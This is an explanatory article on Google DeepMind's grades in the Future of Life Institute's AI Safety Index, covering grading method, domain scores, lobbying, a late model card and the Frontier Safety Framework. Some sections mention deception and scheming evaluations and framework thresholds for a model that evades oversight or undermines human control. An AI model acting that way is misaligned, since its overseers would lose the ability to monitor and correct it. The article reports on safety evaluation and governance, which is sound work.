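# Google DeepMind's grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, 2024–2025

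## How the index grades a company, and what Google DeepMind received

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published editions in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For each edition, a panel of outside experts gave every company a letter grade in six subject areas, which FLI calls domains, and FLI averaged the six into an overall grade. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came second behind Anthropic in the first edition and third behind Anthropic and OpenAI in every edition since.

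| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 (overall only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Risk Assessment | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ | |
| Current Harms | C+ (2.50) | C+ (2.5) | C | |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.5) | C+ | |
| Existential Safety | D (1.10) | D- (0.77) | D | |
| Governance & Accountability | D+ (1.68) | D (1.0) | C- | |
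| Transparency & Communication, later Information Sharing | D (1.13) | B (3.0) | C | |

The scores use the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary, gives the December 2025 domain grades as letters, without numbers. The last figure is from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026).

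The Risk Assessment domain covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons. Current Harms includes safety benchmarks, watermarking and user privacy. A safety framework is a company's published rules for what it will do when a model reaches dangerous capabilities. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

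### FLI and its panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is openly a campaigning organisation. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index among its recent projects, next to the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human. FLI's December 2025 summary gives one aim of the index as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". FLI's other campaigns also appear in the index's first grading sheets. The sheets list Elon Musk's signature on FLI's open letter calling for a pause in AI development among the evidence on his company xAI, and they record that Google DeepMind signed a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, which FLI hosts.

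FLI also chooses the graders. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited the first panel of seven, and FLI says it favoured academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest. It disclosed that one member, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had earlier been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind. The selection rule does not screen for prior views, and several reviewers have built careers on the dangers the index covers. David Krueger works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. The panel therefore seems independent of the companies but not representative of expert opinion on how dangerous AI is.

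The review panel's membership has been fairly stable. Krueger, Revanur, Jessica Newman, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell served on each of the first three panels. For July 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell replaced Yoshua Bengio, who lacked the time, and Kasirzadeh dropped out because of a family emergency, which left six reviewers. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for December 2025, making eight, and the July 2026 panel had seven.

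### From evidence to a letter

FLI first chooses indicators, which are single items of evidence such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its models. It looks for indicators on which companies visibly differ. It then gathers evidence on each one from public material (model documentation, policies, research papers, news reports) and surveys the companies to fill gaps. For the first edition, this took from May 14 to November 27, 2024. FLI puts the results into grading sheets that show the companies side by side on each indicator, with links to the sources.

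The reviewers read the sheets and give each company one letter grade per domain, without grading individual indicators. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may treat a company's lobbying as decisive while another gives it little weight. In the first edition, FLI also encouraged reviewers to draw on their own knowledge. FLI concedes that this flexibility "may introduce inconsistencies".

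Each domain has a written grading scale, which is meant to keep grades consistent. FLI tells reviewers to grade against that scale and not to rank companies against each other, though the first grading sheets used colour to flag differences between companies, which must have made it harder to avoid comparing them. The scales are strict. In the first edition, a C for a safety framework meant that it would "probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk", and a D meant only that it might. An A in Existential Safety required strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI, which no company has offered. A C therefore does not mean average work, and every company scores badly partly because FLI set the requirements for the top grades so high.

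Not every reviewer grades every domain. In the first edition each domain had at least four graders, and FLI picked particular subsets of the panel for Current Harms and Existential Safety. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. For Google DeepMind in December 2024 the sum was:

(2.10 + 2.50 + 0.80 + 1.10 + 1.68 + 1.13) / 6 = 9.31 / 6 = 1.55

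The July 2025 domain scores also average to that edition's overall score of 1.76. When a domain has four graders, one reviewer changing a grade by a full letter moves the domain score by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04.

That sounds negligible, but it can be enough to change the letter. FLI publishes a value for each letter: 0.7 for a D-, 1.0 for a D, 1.3 for a D+, 1.7 for a C-, 2.0 for a C, 2.3 for a C+, 2.7 for a B-, and so on. It does not spell out what happens to scores that fall in between. The grades themselves imply the rule: a company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached. Google DeepMind's 1.68 for Governance in December 2024 earned a D+, although it was 0.02 short of a C- and 0.38 above the bottom of the D+ band. Every other score in that edition fits the same rule. (In July 2025 there is one stray: DeepSeek's 0.85 for Current Harms is a D in the scorecard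 and a D- in the detailed results.)

Google DeepMind's letter grade rose between December 2024 and July 2025 only because FLI does not round to the nearest letter. Rounding would have made the company's 1.55 in December a C-, the same letter its 1.76 earned seven months later. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C for the same reason, when its score slipped from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much over that period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but the company kept its C by a hundredth of a point. The scores are a better guide than the letters, but they still call for some caution, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

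### What FLI changed between editions

The first edition had 42 indicators and covered six companies. FLI used 33 indicators for seven companies in July 2025, 35 for eight in December 2025, and 37 for nine in July 2026. The names of the domains changed little. "Existential Safety Strategy" became "Existential Safety", and "Transparency & Communication" became "Information Sharing".

The domains' contents changed much more than their names. In December 2024, Governance & Accountability had ten indicators, including board independence, commercial partnerships, military work and terms of service. Only one covered whistleblowers and non-disparagement agreements. By July 2025 the domain had five indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. In Safety Frameworks, FLI replaced its own breakdown of each company's document with an assessment by SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit.

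The last domain in the table changed the most. In December 2024 reviewers judged transparency on lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk, a Stanford transparency index and the detail of published safety tests. Only the item on leaders' statements has a clear counterpart in the July 2025 list, whose new items include disclosure of system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and reporting to a G7 process on AI. Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.13 to 3.0, Anthropic's from 1.63 to 3.7 and OpenAI's from 0.88 to 3.0. Three rival companies are unlikely to have all become that much more open in seven months, so the new list of indicators is the likelier cause.

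Without that jump, Google DeepMind's overall score would have fallen. Its six domain scores added up to 9.31 in December 2024 and 10.57 in July 2025, a gain of 1.26. This domain rose by 1.87, while the other five together fell by 0.61. The rise from D+ to C- therefore depends on the domain where the two editions are hardest to compare.

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent companies a survey of 85 questions and lowered the Transparency grade of those that did not engage. The size of the deduction is unclear, because FLI described it as one grade step (roughly 0.3) in its account of the method but as one grade point (1.0) in the grading sheet for reviewers. It is also unclear which companies were penalised. Only OpenAI declined outright, while Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta pointed FLI to public material and left the questions unanswered. If FLI did deduct a full point from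 Google DeepMind, the company's overall score without the penalty would have been 1.72, a C-. If FLI deducted one step, the overall letter grade would have been the same without the penalty. From July 2025, FLI dropped the penalty and made survey participation an ordinary indicator that reviewers could weigh as they liked.

### Where lobbying counted

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has twice moved its indicator for lobbying on AI safety laws to a different domain. In December 2024 the indicator was part of Transparency & Communication, whose grading scale described a D company as one that "opposes safety regulation". For the July 2025 index, FLI moved it to Governance & Accountability. According to FLI, reviewers treated it as a significant factor in that domain and marked down Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta for opposing legislation such as SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In December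 2025 FLI moved the indicator, now called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", to Information Sharing.

Google DeepMind's Governance grade then rose from D to C-, and its Information Sharing grade fell from B to C, as one would expect if a poor lobbying score had moved from Governance to Information Sharing. The other companies' grades can help test this explanation. FLI kept the remaining four Governance indicators under the same names, so removing lobbying should have raised the Governance grades of companies whose lobbying record the July reviewers disliked and lowered the grades of those whose record they liked.

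| Company | July 2025 reviewers' view of its policy record | Governance, July to December 2025 | Information Sharing, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | unfavourable | D to C- | B to C |
| OpenAI | unfavourable | C- to C+ | B to B |
| Meta | unfavourable | D- to D | D to D- |
| Anthropic | favourable | A- to B- | A- to A- |
| xAI | favourable | C- to D | C+ to C |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no public record | D+ to D | D to C- |
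| DeepSeek | no public record | D+ to D | F to C- |

On Governance, all five companies with a record moved in the expected direction. Anthropic is the most telling case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), the web version of the December results, lists governance among Anthropic's improvements, yet the company's grade fell from A- to B-. Losing credit for its stance on regulation explains that drop better than a change in its conduct does. The two big rises, for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have other possible explanations. Google DeepMind had shared details of its whistleblowing policy, and reviewers thought OpenAI's new structure as a public benefit corporation was better than a purely for-profit one. Two new reviewers had also joined the panel.

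Lobbying alone cannot explain why Google DeepMind dropped a full letter in Information Sharing, because OpenAI had a similar lobbying record and kept its B. (In December, the Future of Life Institute advised both companies to lobby less against state-level safety rules.) The index added three other indicators to the domain at the same time: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI for the time being. Google DeepMind had also completed the FLI survey for the first time, which should have helped its grade in this domain.

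The move most likely accounts for some of the rise in the Governance grade and, at most, some of the fall in the Information Sharing grade. This is an inference from the pattern of grades. The weights reviewers used would settle the question, but FLI has not published them.

The question matters little for the overall grade. Google DeepMind's scores in the two domains added up to 4.0 in July 2025, and its December letter grades imply a new total between 3.7 and 4.3. The rise in its overall score from 1.76 to 2.08 therefore came almost entirely from the other four domains, with Safety Frameworks alone up by at least 0.8.

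## The D+ of December 2024

Google DeepMind scored 1.55 in the first edition, second of six companies, behind Anthropic (2.13) and ahead of OpenAI (1.32), Zhipu AI (1.11), xAI (0.75) and Meta (0.65). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) examined Gemini 1.5 Pro, the company's flagship model at the time. More than half of the lead over OpenAI came from Current Harms, where Google DeepMind scored 0.82 higher. It trailed Anthropic in all six domains, by the most in Safety Frameworks. The panel thought Google DeepMind's existing products behaved fairly well but that its plans for more dangerous ones were poor.

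### Current Harms: C+

Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on safety benchmarks. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 tests covering 314 kinds of risk, and its score reflects how often a model refuses harmful requests. Gemini scored 0.822 out of 1, second to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.927 and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.630 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 0.587. It still failed to refuse more than twice as often as Claude did.

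It did even better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On the SEAL leaderboard, run by the data company Scale, Gemini had 8 violations, Llama 10, Claude 16 and GPT-4o 67. In the Gray Swan Jailbreaking Arena, 41 of 3,051 attempts on Gemini succeeded (1.3%), compared with 1.5% for Claude and 4.1% for GPT-4o. The difference between Gemini and Claude is small enough to be chance.

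These comparisons may slightly favor Google DeepMind. FLI listed o1-preview as OpenAI's flagship model, but the AIR-Bench and jailbreak results are for the older GPT-4o. On TrustLLM, the one benchmark for which FLI had o1-preview's results, Gemini led narrowly, 0.741 to 0.722. So in the domain that did most to put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, the comparison was largely with a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

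Reviewers also praised SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI-generated text, images and video. It changes the output in ways that software can detect but people cannot. OpenAI labelled its images through their metadata, which users can easily remove, and Meta and xAI had no watermarks. In its conclusions, FLI urged competitors to follow Google DeepMind's lead.

Other practices counted against the company. Google used people's conversations with Gemini to improve its services, and the panel criticised every company that did so by default. Google reported that about 64% of the energy for its data centres and offices was carbon-free, while Anthropic and Meta offset their emissions. Gemini resisted jailbreaks better than its rivals did, but some still worked.

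### Risk Assessment: C

FLI checked whether companies tested their models for five dangers before release: cyberattacks, biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation, and scheming, which here included a model's awareness of its own situation. Google DeepMind was the only company with a plain "yes" for all five. Anthropic had not tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for scheming, and OpenAI had left its scheming tests to an outside group, Apollo Research.

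The manipulation tests included four trials with 100 people each. In one, researchers measured how much rapport the model built in conversation. In the others, they tested whether it could manipulate people into taking an action, talk them into giving money to charity, and persuade them of a fact or a lie. Google DeepMind had not run an uplift trial, which measures how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Meta had run one, giving 62 volunteers a hacking challenge, first with only the internet and then with its model as well. The persuasion trials could not show whether Gemini would give an attacker that kind of help.

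FLI also doubted whether the tests had shown everything the model could do. Google DeepMind said that it tested "without safety filters". Filters can sit outside a model and block its answers, whereas safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses to help. If the company had switched off the filters but kept the safety training, the model might have refused tasks it could perform, and the testers might have underestimated it. FLI could not tell which version the testers had used and marked this item "partial", while Anthropic and OpenAI both got a "yes". The most detailed paper on Google DeepMind's tests, with 29 pages and a 44-page appendix, covered Gemini 1, the previous generation.

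Outside testing was also hard to judge. Google DeepMind gave several external groups weeks of access to Gemini 1.5 Pro, paid them and let them turn off safety filters. One was a government body, which FLI took to be the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had gone further by letting the UK and US institutes jointly test an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and publish a detailed report. FLI also found no Google DeepMind programme to support outside safety researchers after a model's release.

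The panel credited the company with one of only two targeted bug bounties for flaws in AI models. The credit looks generous, because Google's programme paid for discoveries such as ways to extract training data or steal a model, but excluded jailbreaks. Google DeepMind had also asked professional forecasters at the Swift Centre to predict when dangerous capabilities would appear. A C, defined as a serious effort "with notable limitations", seems a fair grade for this record.

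### Governance & Accountability: D+

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the panel thought Alphabet's need for profit limited DeepMind's freedom to put safety first. Most of Alphabet's directors are independent, but FLI noted that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 51.3% of the shareholder vote. FLI also said that DeepMind had tried and failed in 2021 to win more independence from Google. Anthropic, by contrast, had a trust of five people who had no financial stake in the company and could choose a growing share of its board.

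Two councils at Google DeepMind dealt with safety. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of company leaders, met regularly to make recommendations on developing and releasing models and to comment on impact assessments, evaluations and mitigations. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. FLI's evidence did not show that either council could stop a release. OpenAI's board, by contrast, could reverse its chief executive's decisions under the company's safety framework.

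Military work was a more open dispute. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders secured a promise that its technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes, but Google later sold AI services to armed forces. In May 2024, 200 Google DeepMind workers signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts, which they said broke Google's AI rules. According to the press report that FLI cited, leaders had not responded to their requests.

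It is unclear how much this dispute affected the grade. The published summary of the reviewers' comments on Google DeepMind mentions the constraint from Alphabet but not the military contracts. It includes praise for the company's commitment to safety frameworks and its stated mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". FLI had found no information on how the company protected whistleblowers.

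### Transparency & Communication: D

Lobbying was the panel's main complaint here. Google, OpenAI and Meta all lobbied against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic pressed for changes that weakened the bill, then gave it cautious support, and Elon Musk of xAI backed it publicly. On the EU's AI Act, FLI told reviewers in its sheet that Google had lobbied European institutions "to evade regulations". That description is loaded, and the details of what Google wanted were only in the linked sources.

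Google DeepMind's leaders had been more open about the dangers. Chief executive Demis Hassabis, Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim all signed the Center for AI Safety's open letter on AI risk, and Hassabis and Legg had discussed extreme risks in interviews. FLI added that Google's leadership as a whole had given no such explicit warnings.

Disclosure seems to have mattered less than attitudes to regulation and risk. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks 100 items, of which Meta met 60, Anthropic 51, OpenAI 49 and Google DeepMind 47. The panel still gave Meta an F, largely because the company's leaders had dismissed extreme risks. xAI got the highest score in the domain, 2.23, although it had published no safety evaluations.

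xAI and Zhipu AI, the two top scorers, were also the only companies to answer FLI's survey. Google DeepMind's emailed reply linked to a policy document from October 2023, its safety framework, research papers and interviews with Hassabis and Legg, which it hoped would "help on many of the questions".

FLI probably applied its survey penalty to Google DeepMind. The penalty was for companies that "chose not to engage with the survey", and FLI described Google DeepMind as "not engaged with targeted questions". The grades also fit this reading. Anthropic received only a D+ even though reviewers praised its communication about risk and support for transparency, which makes more sense if FLI made a deduction afterwards. Some doubt remains because FLI told reviewers that the deduction was for companies that "refused to send back our survey", which may not cover a company that replied by email.

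### Existential Safety: D

Google DeepMind says it aims to build AGI. Reviewers wanted a strategy for keeping such systems under control but judged that no company had an official one. The nearest thing Google DeepMind had was a set of posts by its alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

The AGI Safety & Alignment team described three "big bets" in its main 2024 post. Amplified oversight means helping people judge an AI's work even when it is too difficult for them to check unaided, so that training rewards the right behaviour. Frontier safety means testing whether models could cause a catastrophe. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

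The researchers wrote that these bets "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk", and said they were still revising their overall approach. They explained that even perfect oversight during training might not be enough, because a model could behave differently in situations unlike those it had trained on. They wanted to add further protections, such as monitoring and training against deliberately difficult cases.

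The panel found the research useful but immature. It also objected that blog posts could not represent the strategy, plans or principles of the whole organisation. This objection is reasonable, because a research team describing its own work cannot commit Google to delaying a product or stopping a training run. Other posts in the evidence were even further from company policy. One collected the opinions of eight researchers on 43 statements about how AGI might lead to ruin. Anthropic, by contrast, had published a strategy in the company's name, which said it would push for a halt to AI progress if safety proved unachievable.

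Company-level documents did not guarantee a better grade, though. OpenAI had published one, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but scored 0.93 to Google DeepMind's 1.10. Reviewers thought the document contained reasonable principles but no plan. Google DeepMind had between 30 and 50 people working on existential risk, by their own count, while OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers that year. Google DeepMind had also released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for outside researchers to study the inner workings of its open models.

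### Safety Frameworks: D-

The company's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) received the lowest grade. Google DeepMind published it in May 2024 and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025, so the reviewers were grading a plan that was not yet fully in force. The company saw no urgency because it considered the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models", as Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported.

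The FSF is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The first version had seven, in four areas:

| Area | A model reaches the CCL if it can: |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity (amateurs) | significantly help a non-expert to develop known biological threats |
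| Biosecurity (experts) | significantly help an expert to develop new biological threats that could cause a severe incident |
| Cybersecurity (autonomy) | fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity (enablement) | enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on national infrastructure |
| Machine learning research, level 1 | greatly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
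| Machine learning research, level 2 | fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* defined autonomy risk as the potential misuse of models that can act independently over long periods, rather than as AI escaping human control. The framework therefore dealt mainly with what people might do with a powerful model, and it did not set a threshold for a model that deceives its developers.

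Because Google DeepMind tests its models only at intervals, a model could cross a CCL between rounds. Early warning evaluations are meant to prevent this. A model passes one when it is close enough to a CCL that it might reach it before the next round. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's was a twofold increase. With a longer interval, the warning has to come when the model is further from the threshold.

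When a model passes, the company draws up a response plan. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) said that the plan should weigh the model's overall benefits and risks and take its intended uses into account. The plan can restrict how people use the model, and it can strengthen security so that nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The FSF had five levels of security:

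- **Level 0:** standard industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication.
- **Level 1:** limited access to the weights of the most valuable models.
- **Level 2:** no access to the weights by individuals acting alone outside the core research team, with some exceptions for business needs.
- **Level 3:** access only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that log what people do.
- **Level 4:** dedicated hardware for training and running the most valuable models, including chips that protect data during computation.

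Google DeepMind's framework described measures that "may be applied", without committing the company to a particular level of protection for each critical capability level (CCL). If a model passed an early warning test before the protections were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning test. It could therefore respond to a warning by testing more carefully and carrying on, provided that the model did not reach a CCL without adequate security. OpenAI's framework set a firmer limit, allowing the release only of models whose risk was "medium" or lower after mitigation.

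The largest gap was in enforcement. FLI looked for internal arrangements to make sure the company followed its own rules, and for Google DeepMind it wrote "No relevant information". Anthropic had an officer responsible for its framework and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. OpenAI had an advisory group and planned safety drills. Google DeepMind already had its two safety councils, but the decision-making passages FLI quoted gave neither a role. On outside scrutiny, the company said only that it was "exploring" when to alert other bodies and how to involve independent experts. Anthropic had promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and OpenAI had promised independent audits.

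This especially hurt the grade because FLI's scale required some external mechanism to encourage compliance even for a C. Google DeepMind's average of 0.80 means that at least one reviewer gave it less than a D. The panel thought neither its framework nor OpenAI's gave outsiders enough detail to tell whether it would work. The forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* reached a similar conclusion and noted that the whole framework was just six pages long.

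### The response

Google DeepMind seems to have said nothing publicly about its grade. It did not respond to TIME's request for comment for an article published the day after the index, and neither did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The closest thing to a company statement is its email answering FLI's survey, which it sent before the panel had graded anything.

The press covered the result mainly as a story about the whole industry. *IEEE Spectrum*'s headline was "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety", and *Tom's Guide* led with Meta's F. The web page for this edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), lists ten pieces of coverage, and only one, from the Taiwanese magazine *Global Views Monthly*, has Google DeepMind in its headline. TIME mentioned the company's D+ in the same sentence as OpenAI's and explained neither grade.

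Panel members also criticized the industry as a whole. FLI's press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), quoted David Krueger calling it "horrifying" that companies had no strategy to avert a catastrophe that their own leaders considered possible. Stuart Russell suggested that current AI technology might never support the safety guarantees he wanted. If he is right, no amount of extra documentation could earn a company an A for Existential Safety. Tegan Maharaj said in TIME that companies can easily be misled by their own good intentions "if nobody's holding you accountable".

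FLI's president, Max Tegmark, blamed the lack of regulation. He told Kahn (2024), in *Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe*, that AI companies get to invent and enforce their own safety standards. FLI planned to repeat the assessment every six months, and Tegmark hoped the companies would start to compete for better grades as they already did for higher benchmark scores.

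## The C- of July 2025

Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.55 to 1.76 in the second edition, but the company dropped from second place to third. OpenAI's score rose nearly four times as much, from 1.32 to 2.10. Anthropic stayed first with 2.64. FLI's press release was headlined *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) and did not mention that Google DeepMind's score had risen.

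FLI did not explain its choice of headline. A famous company losing its place is easy for the press to report, and FLI wants the index to pressure companies through their reputations. But the headline emphasizes rank, even though FLI told reviewers to grade companies against a fixed standard and not to rank them.

### How OpenAI moved ahead

| Domain | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
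| Risk Assessment | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Current Harms | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Existential Safety | 0.77 | 0.67 | -0.1 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Information Sharing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **1.76** | **2.10** | **0.34** |

The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. It also credited OpenAI with testing its models before adding safety mitigations, giving more detail on outside evaluations, and completing the survey. It praised the company's safety framework, its detailed specification of how its models should behave, and its regular reports on malicious use.

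Hardin listed the whistleblowing policy among OpenAI's improvements since December, but according to FLI's link, the policy dates from October 2024, two months before the first edition. FLI looked more closely at whistleblowing in the July edition, so part of OpenAI's gain in Governance probably reflects a policy it already had.

FLI's explanation also leaves out Current Harms. Google DeepMind led OpenAI by 0.82 in that domain in December but trailed by 0.5 in July. This change accounts for nearly two-fifths of the total shift between the two companies.

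### Current Harms: C+

Google DeepMind's score here did not change. The panel now had results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of its OpenAI results were for o3, the company's current flagship, rather than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's score therefore jumped partly because the comparison was fairer.

On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, Gemini scored 0.91 and o3 scored 0.98. The widest gap was on HarmBench, the part that measures resistance to jailbreaks, where Gemini scored 0.65 and o3 scored 0.98. On AIR-Bench, Gemini scored 0.74, below both o3 at 0.85 and Gemini's own predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 0.82. Gemini led only on TrustLLM, with 0.62 to o3's 0.61.

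Other evidence on jailbreaks was limited. The UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming challenge had no result for Gemini, and the only Gemini model Cisco had tested was 1.5 Pro. Cisco's automated attacks succeeded 64% of the time against that model, compared with 26% against OpenAI's o1-preview. Reviewers still considered SynthID the most advanced watermarking system. Google still trained on consumers' conversations by default.

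### Risk Assessment: C-

This score fell from 2.10 to 1.8, although Google DeepMind described its own tests at least as fully as OpenAI did. FLI rated the detail in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card as "high" for cyberattacks, AI research and deception, and "moderate" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI got "moderate" for both biology and cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's tests were fairly extensive. It added 50 new hacking challenges to its existing set. It also ran twelve deception tests, which it published for others to use. Five tested whether the model could get around oversight, and seven tested whether it could reason about itself and its surroundings.

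The company did less well on how it ran the tests and who else took part. The card did not state whether testers had removed the model's safety training, given it tools or let it try a task several times. Any of these can reveal abilities that a simple test misses. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse dangerous requests, and reviewers singled this out as good practice.

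The card mentioned "third-party external testers" for CBRN risks but did not name them or describe their work. OpenAI named five groups, including the US and UK government institutes, and published summaries from three of them. But the evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its report. No company had hired outsiders to check its internal tests.

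### The late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed three sets of commitments that the company appeared to have broken: to the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct the same year, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Google DeepMind told them on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no model card.

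Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "generally available" and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The card was six pages long, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

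The card in FLI's grading sheet had 17 pages, eight of them on severe risks. Google must have expanded it before FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 24, so the panel graded a much fuller document than Google first published.

Whether Google broke its pledges depends on how strictly one reads them. In the White House commitments, it had agreed to publish reports for all major public releases that advanced the state of the art. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, and Google called the release a preview. But the public was already using the model, and Google was advertising it as better than its competitors. A safety report that arrives three weeks later can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. The criticism therefore seems fair, though OpenAI had also published its report on Deep Research weeks late earlier that year.

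Google also would not tell Fortune whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model. It had promised in Seoul to explain what role outsiders played in its risk assessments, but the longer model card did not name the outside testers, so it was still unclear whether the institutes were among them.

None of the index's 33 indicators covered whether a company published its model card on time.

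### Safety Frameworks: D+

This grade rose from a D-. The company had made a real change in February 2025, when it replaced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Google DeepMind kept seven thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), but revised what they covered and recommended a protection for nearly all of them. The security levels among these protections come from the research organisation RAND, and a higher number means tighter security.

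| CCL | A model reaches it if it can: | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | significantly help a group with few resources to cause mass casualties | Security level 2 |
| Cyber autonomy | make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper | Security level 2 |
| Cyber uplift | cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Security level 2 |
| Machine learning research uplift | speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 pace | Security level 3 |
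| Machine learning research autonomy | fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | Security level 4 |
| Instrumental reasoning, level 1 | understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Instrumental reasoning, level 2 | do the same even while people monitor its outputs | None yet |

The main addition was the last two rows, which deal with deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls this approach "industry leading", but the company admitted that it did not yet know how to protect against a model at the second level.

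The company also tightened its rules for release. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, staff must write a safety case arguing that they have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and a governance body must approve it before the model becomes generally available. That term covers public releases meant for production use without significant restrictions, so a preview might be exempt. In December FLI had found no information on enforcement. The framework assigned the AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company applied it.

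In other ways, the new version was weaker. The first had set target intervals for testing, while the second promised only to test "regularly". The company also wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that tight security at one company does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another. That is a good argument for common standards, but it also lets Google DeepMind decline to follow its own framework whenever a competitor does less.

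The evidence for this domain came from SaferAI, which scored each framework on 66 criteria in four equally weighted groups:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 27% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 34% | 36% | 31% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 36% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 38% | 15% | 16% | 23% |
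| **Overall** | **36%** | **34%** | **26%** | **22%** | **19%** |

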